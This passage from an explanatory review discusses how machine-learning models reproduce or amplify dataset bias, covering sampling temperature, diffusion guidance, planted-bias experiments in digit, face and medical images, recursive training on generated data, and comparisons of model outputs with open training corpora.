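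They then cut the number of images in one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and recorded when the network's accuracy on its training images reached 90%. When the class was cut to 1% of its normal size, the same type of network needed 292% more epochs to reach 90% on that class than it had needed overall. The delay was 164% when the class was cut to 10% of its normal size, and there was no delay at 80%. At 1%, the delay was 145% for a larger network and 450% for a very small one. In census data where the minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set, the delay was 416%.

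The theory covers any sufficiently smooth loss that splits in this way, which could include an image generator's loss, but all of these experiments used classifiers. It also assumes that the loss has no flat directions near its solutions. This assumption often fails for large networks because many weight settings fit the data equally well, although a small penalty on large weights can remove this problem. The lower limits on training time apply to an unlucky path that passes through the stereotypical solution, which not every training run follows. Training from ordinary random starts was faster in the experiments, but the minority still lagged.

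### Amplification between groups of equal size

Equal group sizes do not guarantee equal treatment. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare one model trained on two groups together with two models trained on each group separately. They define bias as the gap in test error between the groups, and amplification as

amplification ratio = gap with the joint model / gap with separate models

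Suppose the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 on the two groups, while the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, a ratio of 2. A ratio below 1 means joint training narrows the gap. This definition differs from the one used for generated outputs, because a model could depict both groups in the right proportions and still make more errors about one of them.

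Subramonian and colleagues worked out this ratio for ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. They first passed the features through a random projection to imitate networks of different sizes. Their theory and simulations show that joint training can amplify the gap even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlation. In these examples, the features have different variances in the two groups and predict the outcome by different rules, so the joint model's weights are a compromise between the two groups.

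The number of parameters strongly affects the gap, and adding more can widen or narrow it depending on the model's size. In one set of simulations, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and models with fewer generally reduced it. When there were more features than examples, amplification peaked where the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of examples.

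Joint training can also help the worse-served group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong labels. Networks trained separately on each colour differed considerably in their errors, but a network trained on both had similar errors on each. It learned from the cleaner red examples the rule that also applied to the green digits. A hospital with unreliable labels for one group might benefit in the same way from pooling its data, provided the disease looks alike in both groups.

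These results come mostly from a linear model with random features. Subramonian and colleagues point out that such a model often cannot learn even a single unit from a modern network, so some causes of amplification may differ in practice. The same concern applies to the random-feature network that Nicoletti and colleagues analysed.

### When the architecture limits what a model can reproduce

More training cannot correct a bias if the network cannot represent the data. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, analysed a small denoising autoencoder, a network that passes a noisy input through a narrow layer to recover the clean original. They trained it on three clusters that made up 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the data. The model reproduced all three, including the smallest, and gave more weight to the more common ones. However, the paper reports only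 the order of the weights, so it is unclear whether the smallest cluster kept its 1/6 share.

The model also generated a fourth cluster that was not in the data. The cause is easiest to see with three equal clusters, where the network's formula treats every point and its mirror image alike. Each cluster it generates away from the centre therefore has a matching cluster on the opposite side, so it cannot produce exactly three. A differently designed network, with four hidden units instead of two, began with four branches but merged two during training and ended with roughly the right arrangement.

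Architecture can also reduce variety within a group. When Cui and colleagues trained their model on data with the same variances and correlations as handwritten sevens, the outputs varied much less than the data. The network contains a direct connection that passes a scaled copy of the input to the output, and a stronger connection gives more varied outputs. The connection's learned strength depends on the average variance over all directions in the data. In real images most directions have little variance, so the connection is weak. Fixing its strength at a higher value made the outputs more varied. A second model trained on the first one's outputs produced even less variety than the first.

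The formulas hold for data with very many dimensions and a network with only a few hidden units. They also assume that the network sees each training example once, which rules out the memorisation that Nicoletti and colleagues studied. Modern image generators are far more expressive, so the result about the extra cluster is unlikely to apply to them directly. But the extra cluster shows that an error in the outputs need not correspond to anything in the training data.

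### Whether longer training helps

The theories lead to different advice on how long to train. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, so that the model has time to learn the minority. When Subramonian and colleagues simulated models with more parameters than examples, longer training increased amplification until it levelled off. For diffusion models, Nicoletti and colleagues predict that continued training leads to memorisation, which may start early for a scarce class.

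Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Bachoc and colleagues mostly tracked accuracy on the training images. When they cut a CIFAR-10 class to 1%, only 50 images of it remained, and a network can score well on so few by memorising them, which would do little for new patients. Subramonian and colleagues measured errors on new data, which is more relevant to a medical model.

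They suggest searching for a stopping time that balances overall error against amplification. For a generator, a developer could save checkpoints and examine each group's share, image quality and memorised copies separately.

### How temperature changes a learned split

Even a perfectly trained language model can amplify a bias when it generates text. Temperature is a setting T that makes the choice of words more or less predictable. The model divides its score for each word by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each learned probability pᵢ to the power 1/T and rescaling:

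new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. At T = 0.7 the exponent is about 1.43. In the example with 66% women, the odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94, become 1.94^1.43 = 2.58, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. Lower temperatures exaggerate the majority further:

| Setting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 66% | 34% |
| T = 0.7 | 72% | 28% |
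| T = 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| T = 0.3 | 90% | 10% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Temperatures above 1 move the split between groups towards equality, while temperatures below 1 take the largest proportion from the smallest groups. An exact 50/50 split stays the same at any temperature above zero. If a model has learned to describe patients from four groups with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 59%, 28%, 11% and 2%. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, it would remove the 5% group.

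These settings act on individual words, not groups of people. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 40%, "woman" 35% and "female" 25%. The two words for women have a combined probability of 60%, but a model that always picks the most likely word will write "man" every time. The bias in the output can therefore be the opposite of the bias the model learned.

An auditor who can set the temperature to 1 and switch off other sampling restrictions will see the split that the model has learned. Comparing it with the split at the normal settings shows how much of the bias arises during sampling. This comparison does not require the training data, but some commercial services do not let users change the settings.

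### How guidance changes a learned association

Guidance, which combines a diffusion model's noise estimates with and without the prompt, has a different effect from temperature. If p(x) is the probability of image x without a prompt and p(x|c) its probability given the prompt c, guidance at scale w is meant to draw images in proportion to

p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) calls this the tilted density. At w = 1 it equals p(x|c). Some papers define the guidance scale differently. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) writes the exponents as 1 + s and −s, so s = 1 is the same as w = 2.

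Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of images of diseases A and B. Men make up 90% of the patients with A and 10% of those with B, so they are 50% of the whole dataset. Now consider only the patient's sex and ask for disease A with w = 2. The weights are

men: 0.9² / 0.5 = 1.62

women: 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02

Men's share is 1.62 / 1.64, or about 99%. The model learned the correct share of 90%, and guidance alone reduced women's share from 10% to about 1%.

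This calculation assumes that the patient's sex is the only clue to the disease. Suppose the images also show a sign that appears in 80% of patients with A and 20% of those with B, whatever their sex. The same formula, applied to all four combinations of sex and sign, gives 97% men. If the sign appears in 99% of patients with A and 1% of those with B, the share falls to 91%. When the disease is unmistakable in the image, the tilted density keeps the share at 90%, because being male no longer makes an image a better match for the prompt. In this idealised setting, the risk of amplification is greatest for diseases that are hard to see.

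Guidance exaggerates features that are more common in images matching the prompt than in the whole dataset, even if only a minority of the matching images have them. If women make up 70% of patients with a disease and 70% of the dataset, a calculation based on sex alone leaves their share at 70%. If they make up 60% of patients with the disease but 75% of the dataset, a guidance scale of 2 reduces their share to 43%, because men, though still a minority of these patients, are more common among them than in the whole dataset. A low temperature would increase the women's share in both cases.

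In practice, guided sampling only approximates the tilted density. The sampler combines the two estimates at each noise level, and tilting two noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to a tilted one. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produce different distributions under guidance and that neither produces the tilted one. The same trained weights could therefore yield different group shares depending on the sampler.

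*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves for simple mixtures that stronger guidance moves samples towards the edge of the range of images that fit the prompt. If the network's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range, which helps explain why strongly guided images often look distorted. In medical imaging, strong guidance could produce too many extreme cases as well as the wrong mix of patients.

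The departure from the tilted density can also make the effect weaker than the arithmetic suggests. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) studied a related type of generator that fills in hidden tokens instead of removing noise. The lowest guidance setting in its simulations changed the distribution only slightly. The 99% figure therefore indicates the likely direction of the effect, but its size in a trained image generator has to be measured, for example in experiments with planted bias.

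## Experiments with bias planted in the training data

The most direct way to test whether a dataset bias causes a biased output is to create the bias on purpose. Researchers build a dataset in which two features occur together at a chosen rate, train a model on it and measure how often they do so in the outputs. If they change only that rate and train again, any change in the outputs beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from the data. Comparing two commercial models cannot isolate the effect of the data, because their architecture and tuning differ too.

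Planting the bias also gives researchers an exact baseline. If they put a red background behind 90% of the zeros in a dataset, they know that figure without needing a labeller to estimate it. After training, they can hold the model's weights fixed and vary only the sampling settings, which separates the bias the model learned from the bias that sampling adds.

### One trained model, many levels of bias

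Roos and colleagues used planted bias to study the sampling settings of diffusion models. Their simplest dataset, Biased MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has an assigned colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. In one version, 90% of the images have the colour assigned to their digit, and the rest have another digit's colour. A short calculation labels each image with whichever of the assigned colours is closest to its average background colour, so labelling error is hardly a concern.

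With two digits and two colours, a higher guidance scale produced a larger share of bias-aligned images, as the theory of guidance predicts. The share fell below that of the training data at low guidance with few denoising steps and rose above it at high guidance, so the same trained weights could reduce or amplify the bias.

With ten colours, strong guidance amplified some planted links and weakened or erased others. At a guidance scale of 13 (12 in the paper, which counts from 0 instead of 1), the model exaggerated the colours assigned to the digits 0 to 5. It used the colours for 6, 7 and 8 too rarely, and it never gave the digit 9 its assigned grey. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes each image away from the average of the whole dataset, which for these colours is grey. By the same reasoning, guidance might strengthen a link between a disease and very old age but weaken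 one between a disease and average age, though the experiment covered only colours.

The aligned share also depended on the number of denoising steps. On the ten-digit dataset, it was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many. In another run, changing only the number of steps moved the share from 0.46 to 0.74, while the digits looked about equally good. The paper is inconsistent about the baseline for that run. A caption gives it as 0.995, which would make all these values reductions, but the text cites the run as an example of reduction turning into amplification.

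Some samplers add fresh random noise between denoising steps. Roos and colleagues expected this to reduce bias by leading the model to rarer combinations, but adding more noise increased the bias. In the models trained on digits, the number of steps affected the bias only when the sampler added noise. Generation began at a noise level of 80, and noise added above level 40 or below level 5 made almost no difference to the bias. At the highest levels the background colour is probably not yet determined, and at the lowest the model is only refining details. By about level 15, an observer could guess the final colour for six of the ten digits.

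Roos and colleagues suggest that added noise moves an image from one path of development to another, and that most paths lead to the common combination. This explanation also requires noise to divert images towards that combination at a much higher rate than away from it. Suppose 90% of images are on paths to the assigned colour and noise diverts 1% of them elsewhere. It must then divert 9% of the remaining images towards the assigned colour just to keep the split at 90%. Amplifying the bias requires a rate above 9%, and the paper assumes such an imbalance but does not measure it. The paper also proposes adding noise early in generation to reduce bias, although its own measurements suggest the opposite effect.

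The next dataset, BFFHQ, contains photographs of faces in which most people labelled young are women and most people labelled old are men. The labeller was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The aligned share again rose with guidance, and with the number of steps when the sampler added noise. It is less clear when this rise amounts to amplification, because the paper gives two values for the dataset's own aligned share. The value is 0.95 in the text and in the graph for the sampler with added noise, but 0.995 in the graphs for guidance and for the standard sampler. Roos and colleagues may have used two versions of the dataset, but they describe only one. An output share of 0.97 would be amplification against a baseline of 0.95 but reduction against 0.995.

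Finally, Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because even with only 673 usable images at the highest setting, the 95% interval around 98.7% runs from about 97.5% to 99.4%. But nobody planted this bias, and they did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the number of steps changes the bias, but not whether any of the settings amplifies it.

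### Which settings reveal what the model learned

The same weights can produce 5.1% women with few sampling steps or 1.3% with many, so it is unclear which figure describes the model. Roos and colleagues argue that a diffusion model's learned distribution is the one it would produce if the sampler solved the denoising equations exactly. Real samplers get closer to that exact solution with more steps. On this view, 1.3% is closer to what Stable Diffusion learned, and the higher share of women at few steps comes from numerical errors that happen to offset the bias.

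This definition applies to sampling without added noise and without guidance, which deliberately changes the distribution. With a perfect network and tiny steps, samplers with and without added noise would produce the same distribution. In the digit experiments their results differed, so either the network's estimates or the sampler's steps must have introduced errors. An auditor who wants to know what a model learned could therefore use many steps, no added noise and no guidance, then check whether doubling the number of steps changes the result.

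Patients and doctors see images made with a product's normal settings, so an audit should use those settings. Reporting the guidance scale, the number of steps and the amount of added noise would let others repeat the measurement. A developer might also reduce bias slightly without lowering the quality score, because the score for the lawyer images stopped improving while the share of men was still rising. But even the most favourable setting produced about 95% men.

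### Planted bias in medical images

Results from coloured digits only partly apply to other images. More steps increased the bias in images of digits, faces and lawyers. But in the small digit models, the number of steps had an effect only with added noise, while in Stable Diffusion it had an effect even without it. Background colour also differs from a social attribute because it fills most of the picture and is unrelated to the digit's shape. A patient's sex, for example, affects many parts of a chest X-ray, and some of those differences may be medically relevant.

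*Are generative models fair?* (2025) applied the same design to photographs of skin conditions. It tested variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the image from it. The training sets contained only light skin, only dark skin, or half of each. The collection had 2,168 images of the two darkest skin types. Testing used 500 of these, which left 1,668 for training, so every training set contained 1,668 images. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and measured the error in the rebuilt images.

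Each group's error fell as its share of the training data rose, so representation affects quality. But with equal shares, the models still rebuilt light skin more accurately. Models trained only on light skin also did worse on dark skin than models trained only on dark skin did on light skin. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. The two groups had different mixes of specific diagnoses, and some images of dark skin showed diffuse rashes that may be harder to rebuild than clearly outlined lesions. Because the photographs were real, changing the balance of skin tones left these other differences in place.

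An autoencoder also estimates the uncertainty in its compressed version of an image. These estimates were about the same for both groups, so they did not reveal the gap. The study measured how well the models copied existing photographs, so it does not show how often a model would depict dark skin in new ones.

Fully simulated images avoid hidden differences between groups. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, built 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. One local deformation represented a disease. A second, the planted bias, appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. They made three versions of the same simulated people, with the planted deformation near the disease, far from it or absent. They trained identical classifiers on each version, starting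 from the same weights, so any difference in the classifiers' results came from the planted deformation.

When the deformation was near the disease, the classifier detected 93.9% of the diseased brains that had it and 73.5% of those that did not. It also raised false alarms in 26.8% of the healthy brains with the deformation and 7.8% of those without it. Without the planted bias, detection rates for the same two groups of diseased brains differed by about one percentage point. Overall accuracy was still higher with the bias (87.7% against 84.8%) because the test scans contained the same shortcut, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred the biased classifier.

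Stanley and colleagues also tested three remedies. Reweighing makes rare combinations count for more during training. Each image gets the weight

weight = share of the group × share of the class / share of the combination

Reweighing gives a diseased brain with the planted deformation a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.35, or about 0.71, and a diseased brain without it a weight of about 1.67. This removed almost the entire gap, and overall accuracy returned to roughly its level without the bias. Unlearning trained the network until a classifier could no longer tell the groups apart from the network's internal activity, but a detection gap of about 12 points remained in the near version. Training a separate model for each group removed the effect of the deformation but created a new gap, because each model was trained on far more of one class than the other.

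These results concern classifiers, and the planted deformations do not represent real groups of people. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) adds that experts must choose which brain regions to alter. Reweighing worked on one known bias with correct group labels, but real scans contain many interacting, unlabelled biases. Later work has brought simulation closer to generative models. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) cites both the brain-scan experiments and a 2025 paper that uses simulated ground truth to evaluate generators.

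Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, planted a bias in a training set of real chest X-rays by selecting which patients to include. At a bias level of 95%, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had pleural effusion. A classifier trained to detect effusion on data with no link between sex and effusion had an AUROC of 0.914 on unbiased test images. The AUROC fell to 0.818 when the training data had a bias level of 95%, and to 0.503, no better than guessing, when every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had effusion.

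They then trained generators on the biased X-rays and used them to produce images in the opposite proportions, to balance the classifier's training set. At a bias level of 95%, this raised the AUROC to between 0.822 and 0.843, depending on the method. At 100%, the best AUROC was only 0.527, because the generators had no X-rays of healthy women from which to learn to separate the features of women from those of effusion. The benefit also varied at lower bias levels, and at 90% one method reduced the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.835.

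Correcting one bias could strengthen another. Older patients in the dataset had effusion more often. One type of generator treated this as a two-way link, so when it made a patient healthy, it also tended to make the patient younger. Its images offset the link between effusion and sex but exaggerated the link between effusion and age. On X-rays from a separate collection, the AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.087 without synthetic images, 0.070 to 0.077 with this type of generator, and 0.052 to 0.067 with the others, so the exaggerated link reduced the benefit for age groups but did not cancel it.

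### When generated data become training data

A bias that one model adds to its outputs can become a dataset bias for the next model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the simplest version with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is a 16% chance that no 2 appears. If that happens, a new die made to match those ten rolls can never land on 2.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that language models lose variety in a similar way, and called this model collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarises the two causes they identified: a finite sample may leave out rare cases, and a model may not be able to fit its data exactly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds a third cause, generation settings that favour likely outputs.

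These causes affect a minority differently. Random sampling has no preferred direction, so over many chains of models the average share of a 10% group stays at 10%. But if each chain continued until only one group remained, the minority would disappear in about 90% of them. A low temperature, by contrast, pushes every chain in the same direction. Take the earlier example in which 66% of patients are women, and suppose that each model learns its training data exactly and then generates at a temperature of 0.7:

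| Generation | Women in outputs, no real data kept | Women in outputs, half of each training set real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 79% | 76% |
| 3 | 87% | 78% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% |
| Eventually | 100% | 81% |

Real data stop the drift here, but the outputs remain more biased than the original records. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that one important way to keep such loops stable is to use a training procedure that produces models about as biased as their training data, which limits how much bias builds up from one model to the next.

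Experiments with images have produced mixed results. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of about 2.8 million captioned images with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions, then trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. As the generated share grew, the gap in how well the model found the right image for a caption widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed the same between skin tones. Half of their tests of this model showed no clear trend. In a separate experiment on captioning models, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model but ended where it started in another.

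Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The real images were already heavily skewed, with about ten times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned people in one labelled subset, so generated images with a similar skew would change little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have hidden the cues a model would use to learn gender stereotypes. If so, the narrower gender gap was a side effect of poor images and might disappear with better generators. The experiment covered only one round of generation and kept the original captions, so it could not show whether small changes accumulate.

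*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tested repeated rounds of adding generated data to the training data, using coloured digits and everyday photographs. It also found that bias did not consistently rise or fall. The change depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. They began with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. In the main experiment, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest. After each round, they tested how well the model recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies, and averaged the squared differences between the two sexes into a gap score. The score rose from 13.2 to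 19.4 over five rounds. The changes for nurses and professors followed stereotypes, with the model favouring women among nurses and men among professors.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general performance does. The first round supports this, since the gap score rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. By the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1. They also report that the model became better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's training data, which may have become easier to predict.

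The pattern was weaker elsewhere in the study. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then returned to 13.5. By then the MMLU score had fallen to 24.6, about what guessing would achieve on a test with four options per question, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model had become worse for everyone. The main experiment showed no lasting increase on a separate test of stereotyped sentences.

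The medical evidence is more alarming, but it comes from extreme conditions. In one experiment, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* restarted each generation from the same pretrained model and trained it only on the previous generation's outputs. The share of male patients in the generated X-rays rose from 53% to 70%, and ages converged on about 60. The Fréchet distance from real images also rose, from 22.9 to 115.9. If the labeller tended to classify poor images as male, this loss of quality would exaggerate the shift in sex.

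Rare findings also disappeared. By the fourth generation, a sample of generated radiology reports contained no masses, nodules or fractures. In another test, the models were always given real X-rays but learned from reports generated by earlier models. The share of reports with no urgent findings despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the fall in a combined safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. It also states that 95% of the final reports called the X-ray normal and that 95% identified a collapsed lung. The second conflict may have arisen because the counting method treated phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings. The general loss of variety is better supported than any single percentage because it appears in many separate measures.

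Making real X-rays 25% to 75% of each generation's training set reduced both the shift towards men and the narrowing of ages, but generating more synthetic images did not. For reports, selecting the better synthetic examples helped when only 25% of the data were real, although it preserved just 93 distinct words, compared with 43 without selection.

According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), several studies have found that keeping all earlier real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. Even then, a rare group can shrink a great deal. The paper therefore uses measurements from a single generation to forecast the chance that good examples of a rare category will fall below a chosen fraction of their original share within a set number of rounds. A hospital could use such a forecast to decide how much real data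 to keep before it retrains a model on records that AI helped write.

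## Comparisons of outputs with the training data they came from

Researchers can test whether a finished model reproduces or amplifies a dataset bias by measuring the same association in its outputs and its training data. Unlike planted-bias experiments, which show what can happen in models built for the purpose, this comparison shows what happened in a model people use. It requires open training data, a way to search billions of documents or images, and a rule for deciding which training examples correspond to a given prompt. Few developers release their training data, and the choice of rule can change the result.

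### Apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion

In 2023, Seshadri and colleagues compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the models' training data, which came from the public web collection LAION. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For each occupation, they also drew a random sample of 500 LAION images whose captions named it. Version 1.4 appeared to amplify gender bias, since its images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images were.

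However, the captions differed from the prompts. On average, 59.5% of captions stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training images of mechanics show women, and that the captions leave out the gender of 64 of the women and 560 of the men. Women then make up about 10% of the images whose captions don't mention gender. A model that reproduced this share exactly would draw about 10% women when the prompt doesn't mention gender. An auditor who compared that figure with the 20% in the whole training set would report 10 percentage points of amplification.

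The data on engineers show the same pattern. Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, which gives a score of 15 points. But they made up 40% of the training images whose captions gave a gender and 10% of the rest. The score is therefore zero when the generated images are compared only with training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't give a gender.

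Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Captions containing "president" often referred to the president of a company or a club, while the model usually drew a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to turn each caption and prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept the 500 captions closest to the prompt. Each correction reduced the apparent amplification, and together they reduced it by about two-thirds:

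| Training captions used for comparison | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't give a gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Only those closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removed the mismatch altogether. Amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that didn't specify a gender. The first figure is low partly because many captions did specify a gender, and the model generated that gender 98% of the time. The second is therefore the better test of the model's output when the prompt leaves gender open.

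With both restrictions in place, amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the prompts but not for the other two, including the portrait prompt. Part of this unexplained amplification may come from CLIP, which helps to interpret the prompts and whose training data are secret. The matching may also introduce errors, since the language model used to measure similarity may have learned stereotypes too.

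Fully explaining the imbalance would not change the pictures, in which only 10% of engineers are women, but it would change the remedy. If the imbalance comes from how people write captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Medical text may have a similar problem. An author may specify "a man with breast cancer" because male cases are unusual, and leave the sex of most other patients with the disease unstated.

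### Later evidence on image generators

Later work supports a strong link between data and outputs but doesn't settle how much amplification remains. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in the dataset, then counted how often women and men appeared in images whose captions mentioned a given category of person. A straight-line fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models.

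This shows that the categories with the most skewed data tend to have the most skewed outputs. It does not rule out amplification, because a straight line would fit perfectly even if every skew in the outputs were twice as large as in the data. The gender labels are probably good enough for this purpose, since the classifier was 90% and 95% accurate on two outside collections. Race was harder to label. The classifier agreed with human labellers (Cohen's kappa of 0.64) almost as much as two people agreed with each other (0.65).

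Roos and colleagues say they did not estimate a LAION baseline for their images of lawyers because of the mismatch between captions and prompts.

Other audits use "amplification" for a comparison with the real workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed women 27.1 percentage points less often than American labour statistics would imply, averaged over the occupations it tested. For the same model, Seshadri and colleagues measured only 3.59 points of amplification after both corrections. These results are compatible because the first compares outputs with the workforce and the second compares them with the training data. The studies also used different occupations and scores, so the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

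### Language models with open training data

For text, the OLMo models make the comparison possible because their developers publish the training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined 220 occupations in OLMo 7B and its training text, Dolma. The study sampled up to 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

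They then generated more than three million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". Their score is the average distance from an even split, so 0 means perfect balance and 0.5 means every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. The training data scored 0.25 and the base model 0.35, equivalent to typical splits of 75/25 and 85/15.

Thaler and colleagues did not restrict the training sentences to ones that resembled the prompts, so the problem with LAION captions may also apply to this apparent amplification. They also counted a training sentence containing both "he" and "she" towards both genders, but discarded any generated text that mentioned both. This difference alone could make the outputs look more polarised.

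Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.21, and the version that also went through preference tuning scored 0.25. The training data had the same score, but the model's bias was different because it now over-represented women in most occupations. The score for healthcare support jobs, which had been almost balanced, rose from 0.02 to 0.37.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3. At each stage of training, they asked the model for short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the main character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If women were half of the main characters in the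 base model's stories about an occupation, these increases would raise their share to 70%, 73% and 76%.

Female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7%, roughly a 52/48 split, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the shift.

The relevant examples may still be in the fine-tuning data. The counts cover about 2.1 million examples of all kinds, while the prompts asked for stories about invented workers. If the fictional characters in the data are mostly women, a count of all gendered words could easily miss that pattern. Some of the first increase may also be due to the wording of the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction.

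### Diseases and demographic groups in pre-training text

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) is the main medical comparison of this kind. It compares how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in training text, which groups a model associates with each disease, and the actual rate of each disease in each group.

Chen and colleagues searched The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, for mentions of 89 diseases and counted how often words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups appeared within 250 tokens of each mention. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of language models trained only on The Pile. They inserted each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the average score the model gave the sentences. They also looked for national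 survey data on the diseases, but found usable data on only 15.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of groups and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings order seven pairs the same way and three differently, τ is 0.4. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

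The models' rankings barely matched real prevalence, with tau near zero for every model size. They usually matched the text better, especially for gender, but agreement was still limited. The text mentioned White people most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models often ranked Black people first. Indigenous people came second from last in the text for 86 diseases, but the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost all of them. The paper's introduction describes the models' scores as aligned with the text at every model size, but its results show poor agreement on the top racial group and generally a weaker match in larger models.

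Frequently mentioned diseases showed no better match than rarely mentioned ones. Post-training did not solve the problem in widely used open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. No model had a tau above 0.35 against real prevalence, across all the sizes, tuning methods and languages tested. The preferred group also changed with the language of the template, as Llama and Mistral models favoured women in Chinese and men in French.

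These results are weaker evidence of wrong medical knowledge than they appear, because the survey data give the rate of disease within each group, while the template is about which group most patients belong to. Indigenous Americans had the highest rate for many of the 15 diseases but make up only around 1% of the population, so a sentence saying that patients are "usually" Indigenous would be false. A perfectly informed model could therefore score badly. Comparing the models with each group's share of patients would be fairer.

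Keyword counts are also crude. Chen and colleagues had too much text to run software that distinguishes "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". And a word near the name of a disease may describe a doctor, a relative or someone without the disease. These counting errors may explain some of the weak agreement between the models and the text.

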